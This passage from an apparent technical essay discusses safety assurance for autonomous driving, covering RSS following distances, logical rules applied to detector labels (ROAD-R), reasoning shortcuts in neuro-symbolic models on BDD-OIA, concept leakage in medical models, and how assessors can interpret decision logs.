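| Response takes 1 second | 63 m | 1,070 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m | 980 |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,700 |

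Drivers will cut into a gap of 68 metres, and the car then has to brake again to restore it. This prevents a normal flow of traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption of an instant stop. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for cars that respond faster than people.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of foreseeable behaviour about which a safety model must make assumptions, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake, but it leaves the values open. Two makers can therefore both follow the standard and keep very different distances. Critics of UN Regulation 185 found the same gap in its "competent and careful human driver". A regulator that fixed the braking values would define part of that driver's behaviour as a distance in metres, which anyone could measure. That would be better than judging an opaque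 planner by the miles it has driven.

### What the rules leave out

A supervisor guarantees only what its rules cover. Marra and colleagues make the general point that a system can provably satisfy a formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended. None of Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes concerned following distance, so a car could have obeyed the following-distance formula and still made every one of those errors. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing safety filters, which check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible, but not whether a command will later take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its journey.

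Hidden road users are harder to account for because they can't be measured. If the supervisor assumed that a child could run out at full speed from behind every parked car, the car would have to crawl down every residential street. RSS therefore also needs a judgement about how fast a hidden person might reasonably appear, and its proof depends on that judgement being sound.

The car that brakes hard on a clear road is an even more awkward case. RSS limits how hard a front car may brake, but the limit in the example is 8 m/s², so sudden braking at 7 m/s² obeys the rules. If the van behind was following at less than the safe distance, the van is responsible for the collision under RSS. That may be the right answer in court, but it doesn't help the van's driver, and the supervisor's log would show no intervention and no reason for the braking.

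Engineers could add a rule that forbids hard braking unless there is an obstacle ahead, but the supervisor would then have to rely on perception to determine whether the road was clear. If perception missed a person, the rule would prevent the car from braking hard. Uber's one-second delay had the same purpose, and in Tempe it delayed braking for a real person.

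## Logic applied to learned concepts: a driving dataset and its shortcuts

A supervisor relies on the perception network's output. Engineers can also apply logic to that output, either to correct the network's labels or to derive the car's action from concepts it has recognised, such as "red light".

Supporters consider systems that apply logical rules to learned concepts readable by design and well suited to certification. Experiments on two sets of driving images support this claim as it applies to the rules. They also show that reasoning shortcuts, in which a learned concept represents something other than what it is named for, can make a system's explanations wrong even when it drives correctly.

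### Rules for a network's labels

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 rules to an existing set of 22 road videos, each about eight minutes long. The videos have boxes around road users and traffic lights, and each box has one or more of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is.

Most of the rules (214) forbid a pair of labels, such as "red traffic light" together with "green traffic light". Others link an action to the road users who can perform it; for example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. One rule requires every box to have an agent label, and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) states some of the rules in plain words, such as "a traffic light cannot turn left". Together, the rules reduce the possible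 combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every box in the videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. The Tempe crash shows why that was wise. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some human labels broke it. Labelling mistakes therefore affected which rules the system would have to obey.

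Six standard detectors, trained on the videos without the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and usually about two. Many of these violations probably came from missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and the share of rule-breaking predictions rose to 99% when the researchers accepted only labels with very high scores. But all six detectors sometimes reported a traffic light that was red and green at the same time.

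### Penalties and correction layers

Developers can use the rules during training by adding a penalty for each violation. A network gives every label a score between 0 and 1, so the penalty needs a form of logic that works with scores. In one common version, the penalty for breaking the rule "not both red and green" is

penalty = score for red × score for green

Suppose the light is red, but the network scores green at 0.8 and red at 0.6. The penalty is 0.48. Further training might lower the scores to 0.6 and 0.55, which reduces the penalty to 0.33. A system that reports every label scoring above 0.5 would still report the light as both red and green.

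A correction layer takes the network's finished scores and searches for the set of labels that satisfies every rule with the smallest total penalty for changes. Giunchiglia and colleagues first gave every change the same penalty, so the layer changed as few labels as possible. In a second version, the penalty was higher for labels that the network usually got right and had scored confidently. The search took about a millisecond at most.

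These results are for the detector that did best with both methods. The accuracy score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the detector places correctly labelled boxes in roughly the right position.

| Version of the detector | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| With a penalty in training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| With a layer that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | None |
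| With a layer that weighs reliability | 30.78 | None |
| With a penalty and the second layer | 31.81 | None |

The penalty improved accuracy by about a point but barely improved compliance, which only the layer guaranteed. Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of several settings for each version, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that a penalty is applied only during training.

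A layer guarantees that the output obeys the rules, but the output can still be wrong. In the example, the layer has to remove either "green", at 0.6, or "red", at 0.55. If both labels are equally reliable, it removes "red", and a red light is now labelled green. This also removes the contradiction, which was a sign that something was wrong, so a maker should log the original scores along with the corrected labels. The rules also can't add a pedestrian for whom the network drew no box, and they don't cover what the car should do about anything it detects.

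### Actions derived from concepts

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images with labels for four possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is an obstacle.

Take a simplified hybrid system with one rule, to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Its network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The car may go only if neither is there, so if the two estimates are independent,

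P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

DeepProbLog, which researchers have often used on BDD-OIA, does this kind of calculation over every combination of concepts. It gives zero probability to any action that would break a rule.

Marra and colleagues consider such systems interpretable by design if the reasoning is simple enough to follow and each concept the network learns means what the people who wrote the rules intended. For certification, they value logic that checks the system every time it operates, because an evaluation before approval happens only once. If nobody can certify the whole system, they suggest certifying single components or limiting the guarantee to stated operating conditions.

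Other supporters go further. Chiatti and colleagues describe a scale of assurance that ends with networks "verified by design", which have the requirements built into their architecture. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose "compliance-by-construction" for language models that handle quality problems in drug manufacturing. A written process model determines the next step, so the language model cannot skip a mandatory approval. They concede that the language model could still misjudge how serious a problem is, even when its output is correctly formatted, and that separate checks must look for such errors. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, add that explicit symbols give people and AI a shared language, which lets people instruct a system as well as understand it.

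If the concepts have the wrong meaning, only part of this case holds. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, the output still complies with the rules and the actions can still be accurate, but people can no longer trust the explanations, and engineers can't safely reuse the concepts in another system. Emile van Krieken and Antonio Vergari co-wrote both the overview and Chiatti and colleagues' paper, so this criticism comes from within the field.

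### An ambulance with the wrong concepts

Suppose developers train a network only on the correct actions, and it learns to label every red light as a pedestrian and vice versa. They then install it in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | The network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
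|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops | Stops | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | **Goes** | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops | Stop |

The ordinary car acts correctly in all four situations, so testing its actions would not reveal the fault. Its explanation is false in two of them, because it stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light. The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a person.

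The example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). There, the network classifies pedestrians as red lights but recognises red lights correctly. This is worse, because the ambulance would also drive on when both a red light and a pedestrian are present.

Formal proof does not protect against this. An engineer could prove that the ambulance always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid, but with the swapped network it would only show that the ambulance always stops for red lights.

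The fault also undermines one of the main practical advantages of written rules, that engineers can change them. After the Tempe crash, Uber could correct its rules on crossing and braking because they were explicit. If a rule uses a learned concept that has the wrong meaning, a sensible correction can create a new hazard, as the red-light exception for ambulances does.

### When reasoning shortcuts arise

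Marconato and colleagues (2023) trace reasoning shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. A shortcut becomes possible when several combinations of concepts lead to the same correct action under the rules.

The study also gives a way to count the possibilities. Let *g* be the real combination of concepts in a scene and *α*(*g*) the combination that the network reports. Training on actions alone accepts every *α* for which

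action(*α*(*g*)) = action(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

In the simplified example, only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must identify it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", and the network can label each as any of the three. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible networks, of which one is right and 26 have learned a shortcut. The count treats scenes with the same real concepts as identical.

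Extra information reduces the number:

| What the developers use in training | Possible networks |
|---|---|
| The car's correct actions | 27 |
| The same, plus the ambulance's correct actions | 4 |
| The car's actions, plus a label for every pedestrian | 4 |
| The car's actions, plus labels for both concepts | 1 |
| The car's actions, with each concept depending only on its own object | 1 |

Adding the ambulance's actions rules out the dangerous swap. The three remaining shortcuts only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which changes neither vehicle's action.

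More images of the same kind do not prevent shortcuts. In the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add pairs of handwritten digits from examples that included every possible pair. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that were nearly perfect at the sums had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the design made each digit's concept depend only on that digit's image. This separation is easy for digits but harder for driving, because a pedestrian and a traffic light often appear in the same dashcam image.

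Separation also failed when the training data covered too few cases. Networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits themselves.

Since shortcuts depend partly on the rules, developers can look for some of them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats shortcuts as symmetries, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every rule satisfied. Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" is a symmetry of the car's rule because it never changes the action. Finding no such swap is a good sign, but the overview by Marconato and colleagues notes that other kinds of shortcut may remain.

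### How far the concepts go wrong in BDD-OIA

For real driving images, Marconato and colleagues used all 21 concepts and four actions. They scored the predictions of both with F1, which is high only if a system finds most of what is there and most of what it reports is correct. The "variety" measure in the table rewards the network for using many concepts across the images.

| What DeepProbLog learned from | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
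|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions and variety | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Correct actions, labelled concepts and variety | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The system trained on actions alone chose actions better than the system with labelled concepts, but its concepts were far worse. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, so an investigator reading its log after a crash would have learned very little about the road.

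These scores do not measure the share of images that a shortcut affected. Even with labels, the concepts scored only about 60, partly because many of the labels relevant to left turns were wrong. The 21-point gain from adding labels is therefore a better guide to the damage than the shortfall from 100. According to the overview, it is hard to say how common shortcuts are in real applications, though researchers have found them in many of the field's standard tests.

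Using the labels also lowered the score for actions by about three points, so McDermid and colleagues' objection to readable models that are less accurate applies here as well. The loss might be smaller with more accurate labels.

### Remedies that need fewer labels

Labelling 21 concepts in every image is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper remedies. One is to train a network on several tasks that use the same concepts, as with the car and the ambulance. In the 2023 study, networks that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored about 0 on identifying the digits, while networks that learned to both add and multiply them scored between 98 and 100. The study did not test this on BDD-OIA, where developers would need a second set of driving decisions that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

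Another approach is to warn the user about shortcuts instead of preventing them. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train a group of networks, usually five to ten. Each is trained to choose the right actions while predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Their average is then about 50% for each concept, so the user can see that neither is reliable. If all the networks predict "green light", that concept stays certain.

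On BDD-OIA, a standard system's confidence in its concepts differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. The group of networks reduced this to 58 points. For the concepts behind moving forward and stopping, the difference fell from 75 points to 14. The warning is therefore fairly useful for those two actions, but the overall difference is still poor.

Developers can also use the uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. In a test with simple coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when the researchers chose labels at random or by a standard system's uncertainty.

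*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a few labelled images to build a prototype, or typical example, of each concept. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes. On handwritten digits, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 out of 100.

The results on real roads were much weaker. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, the prototypes reduced a measure of how much the network merged different concepts from 0.82 to 0.35. But the network still recognised the concepts poorly. Its concept score rose only from 8 to 16 out of 100, and the reported spread was about 15 points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's standard system also scored far lower than the one in the 2023 study, so the concept scores from the two studies are not comparable.

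An assessor should therefore give little weight to a remedy that has worked only on digits. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues still describes finding an effective remedy without expensive labelling as an open problem.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage in medicine

A concept bottleneck model is designed to predict concepts that people have defined and labelled, then reach a result from those predictions alone. This final stage is often learned, so the model may contain no written rules. A medical version might detect haemorrhages and exudates in a retinal photograph and then use them to grade the disease, much as IDx-DR combines the outputs of its lesion detectors.

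The design suits medicine because doctors already have names for the signs they look for. A doctor who disagrees with the model's finding of "haemorrhage" can correct it and see whether the grade changes. Marra and colleagues point out that such models need a well-chosen set of concepts and usually labels for each one, which in medicine take specialists' time to produce. Some newer versions take their concepts from models already trained on images and text, but they can repeat those models' mistakes about what a concept means.

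Labels don't fully solve the problem, because a concept's score can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network scores haemorrhages at about 0.90 in photographs from one clinic and 0.94 in those from another, where more patients have severe disease. A doctor would read both scores as "haemorrhage present". But the final stage could learn to treat the extra 0.04 as a sign of severe disease, even though the second clinic's camera causes it. The explanation would correctly report a haemorrhage but omit the camera's effect on the result.

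Developers can reduce leakage by passing only "yes" or "no" for each concept to the final stage, but this may reduce accuracy because the model loses information about doubtful cases. They can also test for leakage by replacing the network's scores with specialists' judgements. If the grades get worse even though the concepts are now correct, the final stage was probably relying on something else in the scores. Fixed written rules limit how the final stage can use a leaked signal, since nobody trains them to use it.

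A concept bottleneck scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts on BDD-OIA, better on both than DeepProbLog with labelled concepts. Its final stage was a simple learned formula, so accurate concepts evidently do not require logic. But the model also learned extra unnamed concepts, which nobody can interpret, and used them to choose actions. These may explain part of its advantage.

### What an assessor can conclude from the trace

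Suppose a car's log reads "stopped: pedestrian, 0.94". A safety assessor can conclude that the network reported a pedestrian with 0.94 confidence and that a rule then required a stop. If she has also checked the rule and the code that applies it, she knows that the software will command a stop whenever the network reports a pedestrian with that confidence. She doesn't know whether there was a pedestrian, or whether the network will report the next one.

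For that, she needs results on labelled images that the developers did not use in training. Some images should show scenes where the action is the same but the concepts differ, such as a pedestrian at a green light and a red light at an empty crossing. A correct network and a swapped one choose the same actions on these images, so only a test of the concepts can distinguish them. The hybrid design has an advantage here, because an end-to-end model with no named concepts can't be tested this way.

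The number of images needed depends on the fault. A swapped concept is a systematic error, so a few dozen suitable images would probably reveal it. Rare misses require far more images. By the formula used for driverless cars, 300 varied images of pedestrians with no misses give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.01% requires 30,000 images with no misses.

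The assessor should also ask which concepts the rules treat alike, because training on actions cannot have taught the network to tell those concepts apart. Each new rule can change the answer. While cars must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a maker can collect years of good driving data without learning whether its network distinguishes the two. The maker has to test this before adding an exception that lets ambulances pass red lights.
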